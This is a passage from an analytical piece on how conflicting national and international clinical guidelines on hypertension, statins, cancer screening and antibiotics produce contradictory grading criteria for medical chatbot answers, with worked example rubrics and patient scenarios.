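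If she had already had a heart attack, the ACC/AHA panel and WHO would both strongly recommend drugs at 134/84, and ESC would recommend them after three months. NICE uses the same targets for people with and without cardiovascular disease, so this reading alone would not lead to treatment in England. However, she would probably be taking some of the same drugs to protect her heart.

Rubric writers also have to decide how many points each statement deserves, and the American guideline makes this difficult. Jones and colleagues give their strongest class of recommendation to starting drugs in low-risk people when lifestyle change has failed. For the same people, they give only a weak recommendation to a target of below 130/80, saying it "may be reasonable". The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* lists the guideline's ten main points, including the drug rule and a goal of below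 130/80 "for all adults", but omits both ratings. A doctor who writes a rubric from this list could easily give the two statements equal points.

NICE says that applying its recommendations is "not mandatory" and that doctors must still consider the individual patient, but a yes-or-no criterion cannot account for that judgement. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) built 731 test cases from differences between American and international advice, including differences in diagnostic thresholds.

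### What the panels took from SPRINT

The American threshold moved from 140/90 to 130/80 in 2017. The American College of Cardiology's *High Blood Pressure Focus of New ACC/AHA Guideline* (2025) attributes the change largely to new trials such as SPRINT, which assigned 9,361 people in the United States to a systolic target below 120 or below 140. Participants were at least 50 years old, with a systolic pressure of 130 or more and a raised cardiovascular risk, for example from kidney disease or being 75 or older. The investigators excluded people with diabetes or a previous stroke.

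After one year, systolic blood pressure averaged about 121 mm Hg in the low-target group and 136 in the other group. The trial's sponsor stopped it early, after a median of 3.3 years, because the low-target group was clearly doing better. Each year, 1.65% of that group had a heart attack, stroke, heart failure or a similar event, compared with 2.19% of the other group, a reduction of a quarter. In the low-target group 155 people died, compared with 210 in the other. Treating about 61 people to the lower target for a little over three years prevented one event. Fainting, very low blood pressure and sudden kidney injury were more common in the low-target group.

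The 45-year-old woman could not have joined SPRINT because she is too young and her risk is too low. Much of the disagreement between guidelines is about how far the trial's results apply to people like her.

ESC recommends drugs at 130–139 only for people at high risk, which keeps its advice close to the populations studied in the trials. Both ESC and JSH lowered their treatment targets without changing their definitions of hypertension. WHO also varies its advice by risk. At 130–139, it strongly recommends drugs for people with cardiovascular disease and conditionally recommends them for people whose risk is high for other reasons. NICE reviewed SPRINT for its 2019 guideline and kept 140/90 for both diagnosis and target, partly because of the added harms and partly because British clinics do not measure blood pressure as the trial did.

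The ACC/AHA panel went furthest beyond the trial population. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that there are "limited data about the net benefit" of starting drugs at 130 in low-risk people. They rely mainly on PREVER-Prevention, a Brazilian trial that gave 730 people with readings below 140/90 either a low-dose diuretic (a drug that makes the kidneys remove salt and water) or a placebo for 18 months. Fewer people on the drug reached 140/90. But Townsend points out that the trial was not designed to measure heart attacks or strokes. Only three heart attacks occurred, two of them in the diuretic group, which is far too few to judge the drug's effect on heart attacks.

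The panel also argues that blood-pressure drugs reduce risk by a similar proportion in everyone. Jones and colleagues cite an analysis of 48 trials with 344,716 participants, in which lowering systolic pressure by 5 mmHg cut cardiovascular events by about 9% in people without existing disease. At that rate, treating 1,000 people would prevent 13 or 14 events if their ten-year risk were 15% (150 × 0.09), but only about two if it were 2% (20 × 0.09). Reasonable people could disagree about whether preventing two events justifies 1,000 people taking a tablet for ten years.

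The evidence for lower systolic targets in high-risk patients has become stronger since 2017. Three trials in China, with more than 32,000 participants in total, found 12% to 26% fewer cardiovascular events with a lower target than with a higher one. One of them, BPROAD, enrolled only people with type 2 diabetes. Its result matters because ACCORD, an earlier American trial of the same targets in diabetes, had not shown a benefit on its main outcome. That may be because ACCORD's patients had only about half as many events as its designers expected.

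Townsend accepts a target of below 130 on this evidence but doubts that it justifies encouraging people to go below 120. He notes that the trials combine several benefits into one outcome but list the harms separately, which makes the harms look smaller. Jones and colleagues reply, in effect, that the harms are rare, with one extra case of any particular harm for every 508 to 3,222 people treated to below 130. Treating high-risk people to below 130 is now well supported, and NICE's higher target for them looks increasingly cautious. The case for giving the 45-year-old woman drugs is much weaker. A criterion that penalises an answer for leaving her untreated enforces a judgement most of the five panels declined to make.

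### The same reading, measured differently

SPRINT staff had patients sit quietly for five minutes, then averaged three readings from an automatic device, often with the patient alone in the room. Ordinary clinics are less careful. Townsend describes 159 American medical students who were tested on the 11 steps of a correct measurement. They averaged four correct steps, and only one student got all 11 right.

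Poor technique usually makes the reading too high. Townsend cites routine readings as typically about 10 mmHg systolic and 7 diastolic higher than protocol-based ones. If the 45-year-old woman's 134/84 came from a rushed clinic, her pressure under trial conditions might be about 124/77, which is not hypertension even under the American guideline. A doctor who aims for 120 systolic on a routine reading may be treating the patient more intensively than SPRINT did.

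Some critics of SPRINT attributed its low blood-pressure readings to the absence of staff. Jones and colleagues found that the few randomised comparisons usually showed no difference between readings taken with and without a clinician present, as long as both followed the same protocol. How carefully blood pressure is measured therefore seems to matter more than whether a clinician is present.

This is a good reason to confirm a diagnosis at home or with a portable monitor, but home and clinic readings are not interchangeable. NICE treats a home reading as about 5 mmHg lower than the equivalent clinic reading. If the woman measured her 134/84 at home, it corresponds to about 139/89 in a clinic, and one more mmHg on either number would bring her to NICE's home threshold of 135/85, which JSH also uses. Chatbot users often give a reading without saying where it came from, so a criterion needs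 to state whether it assumes a clinic or home measurement. A criterion that requires monitoring outside the clinic at 134/84 goes further than NICE, which offers it from 140/90.

### When 10% is not 10%

All five bodies use cardiovascular risk to decide who gets drugs, and three of them have a preferred calculator that produces a percentage. The calculators predict different things:

| Calculator | Guideline body | What it predicts over ten years | Population |
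|---|---|---|---|
| PREVENT | ACC/AHA | Heart attack, stroke or heart failure | US adults aged 30–79 |
| SCORE2 | ESC | Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | Europeans aged 40–69 without diabetes |
| QRISK3 | NICE | Heart attack, angina, stroke caused by a blockage, or a "mini-stroke" | UK adults aged 25–84 |

A 10% score means something different on PREVENT, QRISK3 and SCORE2 because they count different outcomes and use different inputs. Only PREVENT counts heart failure as a separate outcome. QRISK3 includes angina (chest pain from narrowed heart arteries) and mini-strokes, which are milder and more common than some of the events in SCORE2. QRISK3 also uses ethnicity and the deprivation of the patient's neighbourhood, while PREVENT leaves out race and includes kidney function.

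Risk calculators can differ widely even within a single country. Jones and colleagues treat 7.5% on PREVENT as roughly equivalent to 10% on the older American pooled cohort equations and to 15% on the Framingham score, which SPRINT used to select some of its patients. In 2025 the American threshold for drugs at 130/80 fell from 10% to 7.5%, mostly because the calculator changed, so fewer additional people qualified than the drop might seem to mean. A rubric that still uses 10% would wrongly mark down an answer recommending immediate treatment for someone with a PREVENT score of 8%.

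SCORE2 also varies by country, with separate versions for four groups of countries based on how common cardiovascular death is. Its developers gave the example of a 50-year-old male smoker with a systolic pressure of 140 and fairly ordinary cholesterol, whose estimated risk is 5.9% in the lowest-risk countries, such as Belgium, and 14.0% in the highest-risk ones, such as Bulgaria. According to Practice Nurse, a British professional journal, ESC uses SCORE2 for elevated blood pressure at any age the tool covers, with related versions for older people and people with diabetes. Two patients with identical test results can therefore fall on opposite sides of ESC's 10% threshold because they live in different countries, even though their doctors follow the same guideline.

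A 58-year-old man with a blood pressure of 134/84 might tell a chatbot, "my ten-year risk is 9%". If the figure came from PREVENT, the American guideline recommends drugs straight away. If it came from the pooled cohort equations, he is probably below the American threshold and should try lifestyle changes first. A SCORE2 result of 9% is below the ESC's usual treatment threshold, although the ESC also considers other risk factors when the score is between 5% and 10%. A QRISK3 score of 9% would not affect his blood-pressure treatment, because NICE does not diagnose hypertension at 134/84. The best reply would ask which calculator he used, but it would earn no points for asking under a criterion that reads "recommends medication because risk exceeds 7.5%".

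Even the right calculator gives only an approximate risk. Townsend cites a study in which PREVENT's accuracy differed substantially between four large American health systems, so a criterion that depends on the difference between a 7.4% and a 7.6% risk is more precise than the estimate it relies on.

### Statins for people with type 2 diabetes

Statins lower cholesterol and reduce the risk of heart attacks and strokes. For people with type 2 diabetes and no cardiovascular disease, the American and English guidelines differ on whether to use a risk calculator. The ACC/AHA cholesterol guideline of 2018 and the American Diabetes Association's annual standards recommend a moderate-intensity statin from age 40 to 75, whatever the calculated risk. NICE recommends offering 20 mg of the statin atorvastatin when the QRISK3 score is at least 10%.

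For a 45-year-old woman with well-controlled diabetes and a QRISK3 score of 6%, the two guidelines could produce these criteria:

| | American guidance | NICE |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Recommends a statin because she has diabetes and is over 40 | Uses QRISK3 and explains that NICE offers a statin from 10% |
| Negative | Tells her she doesn't need a statin because her calculated risk is low | Tells her that everyone her age with diabetes should take a statin |

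An answer that follows either guideline closely will fail both of the other's criteria. But this disagreement is milder than the one over hypertension. NICE tells doctors not to rule out a statin just because the score is below 10%, if the patient wants one or the calculator may be underestimating her risk. A doctor in England could therefore prescribe the statin that an American doctor would recommend, but the two would differ in how firmly they advised it. The conflict also fades as patients get older, because most people with type 2 diabetes eventually pass 10% on QRISK3.

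The American age range matches that of CARDS, a British and Irish trial published in 2004, in which 2,838 people aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes took atorvastatin or a placebo. Those assigned the statin had 37% fewer major cardiovascular events. Participants also needed at least one other risk factor, such as smoking or high blood pressure, so the American recommendation covers some people at lower risk than those in the trial. NICE's method directs treatment to people with more to gain, but it relies on a calculator that can underestimate a younger patient's lifetime risk.

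An answer can fail a criterion based on another country's guideline even when both guidelines lead to the same prescription. American guidelines class 20 mg of atorvastatin as moderate intensity, while NICE classes the same dose as high intensity. An answer that follows NICE and recommends "a high-intensity statin, atorvastatin 20 mg" could lose the points for the American criterion "recommends a moderate-intensity statin".

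## What criteria follow from different cancer screening ages?

Cancer screening tests people who feel well. Most of them do not have the cancer, so the test can only harm them, and every guideline panel has to pick a starting age at which the benefit to a few people justifies testing the rest. For breast cancer, official starting ages range from 40 to 50, so an answer that is correct in one country for a woman aged 40 to 49 can be wrong in another.

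### Breast screening in five sets of advice

The advice below is for women at average risk, meaning they have never had breast cancer and have no high-risk gene variant or strong family history. The test is a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast.

| Body | Ages | Interval | Advice at 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPSTF, 2024 | 40–74 | 2 years | Have a mammogram |
| UK programme | 50 to 71st birthday | 3 years | No routine mammogram |
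| Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care, 2018 guideline and 2024 draft | 50–74 | 2–3 years | Suggests against routine screening, but a woman who knows the benefits and harms may choose it |
| European Commission Initiative on Breast Cancer | 45–74 | 2 or 3 years to age 49, 2 years to 69, then 3 years | Suggests no mammogram |
| WHO, 2014, for well-resourced health systems | 50–69 | 2 years | Only in a closely monitored programme |

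Only the USPSTF recommends a routine mammogram at 42. Its *Final Recommendation Statement* gives screening from 40 to 74 a grade B, based on moderate certainty of a moderate net benefit. In 2016, the USPSTF gave screening in the forties a grade C and left the decision to the individual woman, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *USPSTF lowers recommended screening age for breast cancer to 40 years*. A criterion written in 2023 from the American guideline would therefore be out of date now.

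The ages also need careful wording. In England a woman's first screen should take place between her 50th and 53rd birthdays, according to the programme's *Breast screening supporting information*, so "the NHS will screen you at 50" is wrong for many women. "Screening ends at 71" is true only of the invitations, because women over 71 can still have a free mammogram every three years if they ask, according to the official leaflet *71 or over?*.

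Canada also has no single answer on breast screening. Its task force makes only conditional recommendations, even for women in their fifties and sixties, and the provinces run the programmes. Since October 2024, Ontario has let women book their own mammograms from age 40.

### The British authority is not NICE

The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers on screening, and ministers in each of the four UK countries decide. A rubric writer who wants British advice will probably think of NICE instead, which covers blood pressure, statins and most other treatment. The committee's *Breast cancer* page mentions NICE only in a list of 23 organisations that have asked to comment.

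A criterion that requires an answer to "follow NICE" on mammograms therefore names the wrong authority and could lead to wrong grades. NICE's guideline on familial breast cancer recommends yearly mammograms from 40 to 49 for women at moderately raised risk because of their family history. A grading model that searched NICE for "mammogram, age 42" could find that recommendation and penalise a correct answer to a woman at average risk.

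Breast screening in the UK began in 1988, before the committee existed, and the committee has never formally reviewed the case for it. The programme rests partly on a 2012 independent review, chaired by Sir Michael Marmot, which concluded that screening should continue.

### A 42-year-old asks about a mammogram

A 42-year-old woman at average risk, with no symptoms, asks a chatbot whether she should have a mammogram. A doctor could write these two rubrics, one from the USPSTF's advice and one from the UK programme's:

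| Criterion | US points | UK points |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a mammogram every two years, starting now | +6 | – |
| Explains that routine screening starts at 50 | – | +6 |
| Warns that false alarms are common | +2 | +2 |
| Tells her to have any lump checked without waiting for screening | +2 | +2 |
| Tells her to wait until 50 | −5 | – |
| Tells her she should have routine mammograms now | – | −5 |

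Suppose four answers all give the warning about false alarms and the advice about lumps, and differ only in what they say about screening:

| Answer | US score | UK score |
|---|---|---|
| "Have one every two years from now." | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| "Wait. Routine screening starts at 50, and your first invitation will come by 53." | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| "It's a personal choice at your age. Talk it over with your doctor." | 0.4 | 0.4 |
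| "Have one every year from now." | 0.4 | −0.1 |

The first two answers swap ranks when the rubric changes. If the woman lives in Leeds, the answer telling her to wait is correct, but the American rubric wrongly lowers its score by 11 points, on a scale with a maximum of ten, because the answer fails to earn six points and loses another five. The "personal choice" answer follows the USPSTF's 2016 advice and is close to what the Canadian task force suggests, but it gets a mediocre score under both rubrics.

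The guidelines conflict more sharply on screening than on blood pressure, where all five would start the 45-year-old on diet and exercise. Screening has no shared first step like that, because this woman either has the X-ray or doesn't.

### What screening does for 1,000 women

The three numbers that matter most are deaths prevented, false positives and overdiagnoses. A false positive is a result that leads to more tests for a woman who does not have cancer. An overdiagnosis is the detection of a real cancer that would never have caused her problems. Doctors can't tell which cancers those are, so they treat nearly all the cancers that screening finds, with surgery and often radiotherapy.

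For the USPSTF, Amy Trentham-Dietz and colleagues used computer models to compare starting ages. *USPSTF Recommends Breast Cancer Screening for Women Aged 40 to 75 Years* reports their estimate that 3D mammograms every two years from 40 to 74 would cut breast cancer deaths by 30%. The table compares their estimates per 1,000 women with those from the evidence review for the Canadian task force's 2024 draft.

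| Source | Screening | Deaths prevented | False positives | Overdiagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPSTF models | From 50 to 74 | 6.7 | about 870 | about 12 |
| USPSTF models | From 40 to 74 | 8.2 | 1,376 | 14 |
| Canadian review | Ages 40–49, over ten years | 0.27 | about 370 | about 2 |
| Canadian review | Ages 50–59, over ten years | 0.50 | about 365 | about 2 |

The American false positives can exceed 1,000 because a woman who starts at 40 has 18 mammograms by 74 and may have more than one false alarm. The two sources are not directly comparable. The American models follow women for life and assume that every woman attends every screen and gets the right treatment, which overstates the benefit of screening. The Canadian estimates come mainly from older trials and stop at ten years, which probably understates it.

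Overdiagnosis is the least certain estimate. The individual American models ranged from 4 to 37 cases per 1,000 women around that figure of 14. The Marmot review estimated that the British programme prevents about 1,300 deaths a year, with about three women overdiagnosed for each death prevented. That is roughly 4 deaths prevented and 13 women overdiagnosed per 1,000 women invited to screening for 20 years from age 50. The American models imply fewer than two women overdiagnosed per death prevented.

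False positives depend on the health system as well as the woman's age. Under English standards, screening units should call back fewer than 9% of women after a first mammogram and fewer than 4% after later ones. A woman in England has about seven routine screens, so even at those limits 1,000 women would be called back about 330 times in total (90 + 6 × 40), including the times when cancer is found. The American models predict more than twice as many false positives over the same ages, partly because American women have more screens and American radiologists call back more women after each one.

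**The trial of women in their forties.** The best direct evidence on starting at 40 is British. The UK Age trial recruited 160,921 women aged 39 to 41 in the 1990s and randomly assigned a third of them to yearly mammograms until 48. The rest had no screening until the national programme invited them at about 50. Deaths from breast cancers diagnosed before that first invitation make up the trial's main result, which AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. trial shows earlier breast screening has benefit* gives by length of follow-up:

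| Years of follow-up | Deaths, screened from 40 (53,883 women) | Deaths, screened from 50 (106,932 women) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 83 | 219 | 0.75 |
| 10 or more | 126 | 255 | 0.98 |

In the first ten years, early screening prevented about one death for every 2,000 women invited. The researchers calculated that 1,150 women would need to be screened to prevent one death. This number is lower partly because many of the invited women did not attend. Early screening saved 11.5 years of life per 1,000 women, an average of about four days each. It initially found more cancers than were found in the other women, but the difference disappeared once those women had their first national screen, which suggests that early screening added little overdiagnosis.

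The researchers concluded that starting at 40 could save lives. Wise (2020) reported in *Breast cancer*, for the BMJ, that critics said the trial had "found the opposite" and that treatment had improved greatly since it began. Over the whole follow-up, the women screened early had about 12% fewer deaths, a difference that was not statistically significant. Better treatment leaves fewer deaths for screening to prevent. But mammograms have improved too, and the trial did show a benefit in the first ten years, when one from the extra screens was most likely to appear. The trial supports a small benefit, and panels argue about its size.

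### How many false alarms is a life worth?

A panel that accepted every American estimate could still choose to start screening at either 40 or 50, depending on how many false positives it would accept to prevent one death. Starting at 40 instead of 50 prevents about 1.5 more deaths per 1,000 women and causes about 500 more false positives, or about 330 for each extra death prevented. Screening from 50 to 74 causes about 130 false positives per death prevented. A panel would therefore start at 50 if its limit were 200 false positives per death prevented, but at 40 if its limit were 1,000.

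Different estimates can produce the same split. By the Canadian estimates, screening women in their forties causes about 1,400 false positives per death prevented, compared with 730 for women in their fifties. The panel that would accept 1,000 false positives per death prevented starts screening at 40 if it trusts the American models and at 50 if it trusts the Canadian review. These ratios leave out overdiagnosis, which most women would mind far more than a false alarm. Counting it would strengthen the case for starting later.

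Much of the dispute is therefore about values, but not all of it. Equity also influenced the USPSTF, which notes that Black women are about 40% more likely than White women to die of breast cancer and calls for more research on whether different screening would help them. The British case for waiting until 50 is that younger women are less likely to have breast cancer and have denser breasts, which make mammograms less reliable, according to Breast Cancer Now's *Frequently asked questions about breast screening*.

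The UK is waiting for results from AgeX, its own very large trial, which offers some women an extra screen at 47 to 49 or after 70. The 2012 review called the effect of screening outside ages 50 to 69 "very uncertain", according to the University of Oxford's page about the trial. In Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*, the government replied that the screening committee would make no recommendation on the starting age until AgeX reported. The researchers hoped for early results by 2026, but Cancer Research UK's *A trial to evaluate an age extension* gives 2032 as the earliest date for the final results. Those results will provide little evidence about starting at 40, because the younger women in the trial are offered only one extra mammogram, at 47 or later.

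### American bodies that disagree with each other

Suppose the chatbot knows that the woman lives in Ohio. That rules out the British answer, but it still leaves three American ones:

| Body | Positive criterion at 42 | Mammograms by age 74 |
|---|---|---|
| USPSTF, 2024 | Recommends one every two years, starting now | 18 |
| American Cancer Society, 2015 | Explains that she can start yearly mammograms now or wait until 45 | 20, or 25 if she starts at 40 |
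| American College of Radiology | Recommends one every year, starting now | 35 |

The American Cancer Society, a charity, strongly recommends that women start regular mammograms at 45. It recommends less strongly that they have one every year until 54, and from 55 they can switch to every two years. The American College of Radiology, the professional society of the doctors who read mammograms, advises yearly screening with no fixed stopping age.

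An answer that closely follows any one of the three will miss the main criterion of the other two. "Every year" scored 0.4 on the American rubric above, although the radiologists recommend it. The USPSTF considered the alternatives and judged the evidence sufficient for a mammogram every two years "rather than annual scans or personalized screening decisions", in the words of AuntMinnie's *USPSTF finalizes breast cancer screening recommendations*.

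The same trade-off explains this disagreement. In the USPSTF's models, yearly screening prevented more deaths than screening every two years but caused more false positives and overdiagnosis. In one nonrandomized study, the two intervals led to similar numbers of advanced cancers. The College gives most weight to finding cancers early, while the USPSTF considers how much the extra mammograms add. Both positions are defensible, and knowing where a patient lives isn't enough to decide which one a criterion should reward.

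### Bowel, cervical and prostate cancer

The American Cancer Society recommends starting breast and cervical cancer screening later than the USPSTF does, but it now supports prostate cancer testing more strongly, so neither body is consistently more cautious about screening.

| Cancer | USPSTF | American Cancer Society | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel | 45–75 | 45–75 | 50–74, stool test every two years |
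| Cervical | 21–65, every three or five years depending on age and test | 25–65, preferably a test for the virus HPV every five years | 25–64, every five years after a negative HPV test |
| Prostate | Personal decision at 55–69, advises against from 70 | Regular PSA testing | Men aged 45–61 with a BRCA2 variant and a family history, every two years |

Both American guidelines recommend bowel screening for a 47-year-old, but England does not routinely offer it at that age. The American Cancer Society and England both advise a 23-year-old to wait for cervical screening, while the USPSTF recommends it at her age, so it would be wrong to label these positions "American" and "British". England's cervical screening interval for women under 50 was three years until it changed in July 2025.

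Prostate screening advice changed on both sides of the Atlantic in 2026. The PSA test measures a protein that rises with prostate cancer but also with harmless conditions. In March the UK National Screening Committee decided against screening all men and in favour of a small programme for men with a harmful variant of the BRCA2 gene and a family history of breast, ovarian, pancreatic or prostate cancer. Its *Prostate cancer* page explains that wider screening is likely to do more harm than good, chiefly through incontinence and erectile dysfunction in men who never needed treatment. Cancer Research UK's *UK NSC recommends prostate cancer screening for men* (2026) supported that judgement, citing several large trials.

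The UK National Screening Committee could not tell whether prostate cancer screening would do more good than harm for Black men, who have a higher risk of the disease. The government is paying to keep the committee's model in use for another three years so that new evidence can change the result, according to the committee's *The UK NSC's prostate cancer screening model will remain open* (2026).

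The health minister Hodgson (2026) told Parliament on 2 June that England would adopt the prostate cancer screening programme. The criterion "The UK does not screen for prostate cancer" was sound at the start of the year but is now wrong for a few men in England. Other men there can still ask their doctor for a PSA test from age 50, after discussing its risks, so a criterion should not penalise an answer for mentioning this option.

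*American Cancer Society Updates Prostate Cancer Screening Guidelines* (Shroff, 2026) reports that in November the society, by contrast, recommended regular PSA testing. Shroff writes that more than 333,000 diagnoses and more than 36,000 deaths are expected in the United States in 2026. Supporters of testing will focus on the deaths, while sceptics will focus on there being about nine diagnoses for each death. Diagnoses outnumber deaths partly because treatment works and partly because many prostate cancers grow too slowly to kill.

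The USPSTF's current prostate advice dates from 2018, so Yang and colleagues' criterion about "the latest clinical guidelines" would presumably now favour the charity's newer advice, even though the USPSTF's grades decide what insurers must cover.

### The American panel in 2026

Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members* (2026) reports that USPSTF meetings were cancelled, the panel's chair and vice-chair were removed, and the Supreme Court confirmed the health secretary's authority over the panel. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. then appointed eight of its 16 members in September (HHS, *Secretary Kennedy Announces New Appointments to U.S. Preventive Services Task Force*, 2026). The panel resumed deliberations in November after more than 18 months (The Cancer Letter, *USPSTF convenes first meeting in over a year*, 2026).

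The new panel took up three recommendations, including cervical screening but not breast screening, so the 2024 breast advice stands. AcademyHealth, an American association of health researchers, reports in *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) that some members said health department officials had edited the cervical recommendation, including by removing references to race and ethnicity. Those members objected when staff described the changes as editorial. AcademyHealth judges that the members themselves asked the right questions. It also notes that the new appointments bring in more specialists, who tend to start from the disease rather than the healthy person.

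Members also proposed a working group on cost-effectiveness. The US panel has long excluded cost from its grades, while the UK committee used a cost-effectiveness model in its prostate review. If the US panel began to consider cost, its screening ages could move towards the UK's without any new evidence about cancer.

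## What criteria follow from different antibiotic recommendations?

A blood-pressure tablet or a mammogram mainly affects the patient, but an antibiotic also affects other people because it kills vulnerable bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply and spread. Guideline bodies therefore weigh the benefit to the patient against the harm that resistance does to others. They also have to consider which bacteria are common locally, so two bodies can recommend different drugs for the same infection and both be right for their own patients.

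WHO's AWaRe classification groups antibiotics by how much they encourage resistance. *Access* antibiotics such as amoxicillin carry the least risk and are usually the first choice. *Watch* antibiotics such as ciprofloxacin carry more risk, and doctors should keep *Reserve* antibiotics for infections that resist other drugs. In 2024, UN member states set a target for Access drugs to make up 70% of human antibiotic use by 2030. WHO's accompanying AWaRe book gives a drug, dose and number of days for more than 30 common infections.

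### A child with a sore throat

A ten-year-old girl has had a sore throat and a fever for two days. The glands in her neck are tender, and her tonsils are slightly red but have no pus. She has no cough or runny nose. Her father asks a chatbot whether she needs antibiotics. Viruses cause most sore throats. The main bacterial cause is group A streptococcus, or strep, which accounts for about a quarter of cases in children.

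NICE asks doctors to judge from the symptoms who is likely to benefit from an antibiotic. One scoring system it uses, FeverPAIN, gives a point each for fever, pus on the tonsils, seeing a doctor within three days, severely inflamed tonsils, and having no cough or cold. The girl scores 3 if her father takes her to a doctor today. For a score of 2 or 3, NICE suggests either no antibiotic or a back-up prescription, which the family uses only if she has not started to improve within three to five days or gets much worse.

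NICE also accepts the older Centor score, which gives a point each for fever, pus on the tonsils, tender neck glands and no cough. The girl scores 3 on that too, but for a Centor score of 3 NICE suggests considering immediate antibiotics or a back-up prescription. Only a back-up prescription fits the advice for both scores.

American doctors test for the bacterium. The CDC says anyone with a positive strep test needs antibiotics, whatever their age, and a child over three with a negative rapid test should also have a throat culture. In 2025 the Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) recommended using symptom scores to decide whom to test, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *IDSA recommends use of scoring systems to guide testing for Group A*. The girl's symptoms would therefore lead a doctor in Ohio to swab her throat, while a doctor in Leeds would use them to decide whether to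 prescribe antibiotics.

| Where she lives | Positive criterion | Negative criterion |
|---|---|---|
| England | Suggests a back-up prescription or no antibiotic yet | Tells her father she needs a strep test |
| United States | Advises a strep test, with antibiotics if it is positive | Suggests a back-up prescription without a test |
| A place with no strep tests and a lot of rheumatic fever | Advises starting penicillin now | Tells her father to wait and see whether she improves |

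The English and American criteria conflict over whether to treat. If the girl has strep, an American doctor will prescribe an antibiotic, but in England she may recover without being diagnosed.

NICE's approach makes sense if the aim is to help her feel better, since antibiotics shorten a sore throat by only about 16 hours on average. A positive test also does not prove that strep is making her ill. *Acute pharyngitis in children and adults* (Pellegrino, Timitilli and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of 19 guidelines, notes that about 10% of children without symptoms carry the bacterium. Suppose 25 of 100 children with sore throats have a strep infection, and a tenth of the other 75 are carriers. A perfect test would be positive for 32 or 33 children, including seven or eight whose illness has another cause. The paper also cites an English assessment that found rapid tests unlikely to be worth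 their cost compared with symptom scores alone.

The CDC aims to relieve symptoms, stop the infection from spreading, and prevent complications. One complication, rheumatic fever, explains much of the disagreement between guidelines.

### Where rheumatic fever is common

Rheumatic fever is an immune reaction that usually begins 10 to 21 days after a strep infection and can permanently damage the heart valves. WHO (2024) estimates that the resulting heart disease affected 55 million people in 2021 and killed 360,000. Rheumatic fever is now rare in most of Europe and North America but still common in sub-Saharan Africa, parts of Asia, the South Pacific and some Indigenous communities in rich countries.

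In developing countries, 0.3–3% of untreated strep throats lead to rheumatic fever, according to RHD Action's *Pharyngitis*. WHO's evidence review found that antibiotics roughly halve the odds. At those rates, doctors would need to treat 70 to 700 children with strep to prevent one case of rheumatic fever.

The benefit is far smaller in a country like England. WHO calls a population low-risk if fewer than 2 in 100,000 children aged 5 to 14 get rheumatic fever each year. It cites a global estimate of about 22 strep throats a year for every 100 children of that age. In a low-risk population, 100,000 children would therefore have about 22,000 strep throats and fewer than two cases of rheumatic fever a year. Doctors would have to treat at least 22,000 children to prevent one case. This calculation understates the benefit somewhat, because some of those children already receive antibiotics.

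Suppose the girl lives in a Ugandan village whose clinic has no strep tests. WHO strongly recommends antibiotics for children in such places when strep seems likely, meaning a fever but no cough or runny nose. The evidence has very low certainty, but the possible harm is severe enough to justify a strong recommendation under one of GRADE's exceptions. WHO decided against recommending antibiotics for every child with a sore throat, even in high-risk places, because of the cost, side effects and resistance.

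Both the English and the American criteria would penalise the correct answer in that village. The American one requires a test the clinic doesn't have. The English one rewards telling her father to wait, which could leave her with a damaged heart. Using the Ugandan criterion in Leeds would harm the child less, since she would mostly risk an upset stomach or a rash, but repeating that mistake across a country would lead to many unnecessary prescriptions.

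The criterion "follows WHO" would not determine which recommendation a response should follow, because WHO's documents differ. As Pellegrino and colleagues describe it, the AWaRe book lets doctors in low-risk places withhold antibiotics even when strep is likely. WHO's 2024 guideline strongly recommends treating everyone with a positive test, with no exception for low-risk places. The AWaRe book also relies on the Centor score, while the 2024 panel found too little evidence to recommend any score.

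Knowing the patient's country isn't always enough to determine the right advice. Under New Zealand's guideline, doctors start antibiotics at once for patients at high risk of rheumatic fever and stop them if a throat culture is negative. Low-risk patients get antibiotics only if they have severe symptoms or could easily infect others through work or study. The risk depends on factors such as Māori ethnicity, overcrowded housing and previous rheumatic fever, which a parent asking about a sore throat may not mention.

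### A bladder infection

A 28-year-old woman who is not pregnant has had pain when urinating since yesterday, with no fever or back pain. She asks which antibiotic she needs and for how long. Three bodies list these first choices:

| Guideline | Drug and length of course |
|---|---|
| NICE | Nitrofurantoin for 3 days, or trimethoprim for 3 days if the risk of resistance is low |
| IDSA, 2010 | Nitrofurantoin for 5 days, co-trimoxazole for 3 days if local resistance is below 20%, or a single dose of fosfomycin |
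| WHO AWaRe book | Nitrofurantoin for 5 days, trimethoprim or co-trimoxazole for 3 days, or amoxicillin-clavulanate for 3–5 days |

NICE, IDSA and WHO all accept nitrofurantoin but differ on how long to treat. The simplest pair of conflicting criteria would therefore be "recommends nitrofurantoin for three days" from NICE and "recommends nitrofurantoin for five days" from IDSA or WHO. An answer that follows NICE would lose all the points for the second criterion despite naming the right drug.

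The guidelines can also conflict over which drug to use. WHO and One Health Trust's *Uncomplicated Urinary Tract Infection (UTI)*, part of a set of guidelines for Africa, both list amoxicillin-clavulanate among their first choices. Because drugs of that family work less well, IDSA's *Acute Uncomplicated Cystitis and Pyelonephritis in Women* (2010) reserves them for women who cannot take the recommended ones. IDSA also has doctors check whether a drug is available before choosing it. A longer list of first choices helps a clinic that often runs out of nitrofurantoin, so an American criterion that penalises amoxicillin-clavulanate could penalise the best treatment such a clinic can offer.

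Guidelines differ somewhat on whether the patient needs treatment straight away. NICE allows the prescriber, after considering her symptoms and preferences, to give her a back-up prescription to use if she has not started to improve after 48 hours.

### When a first-choice drug stops working

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, causes most bladder infections. When NICE wrote its guideline in 2018, about 30% of the *E. coli* in urine samples from English laboratories resisted trimethoprim, and under 3% resisted nitrofurantoin. In the late 1990s, about 22% of *E. coli* from women's urine samples in the western United States resisted co-trimoxazole, compared with about 10% in the Northeast.

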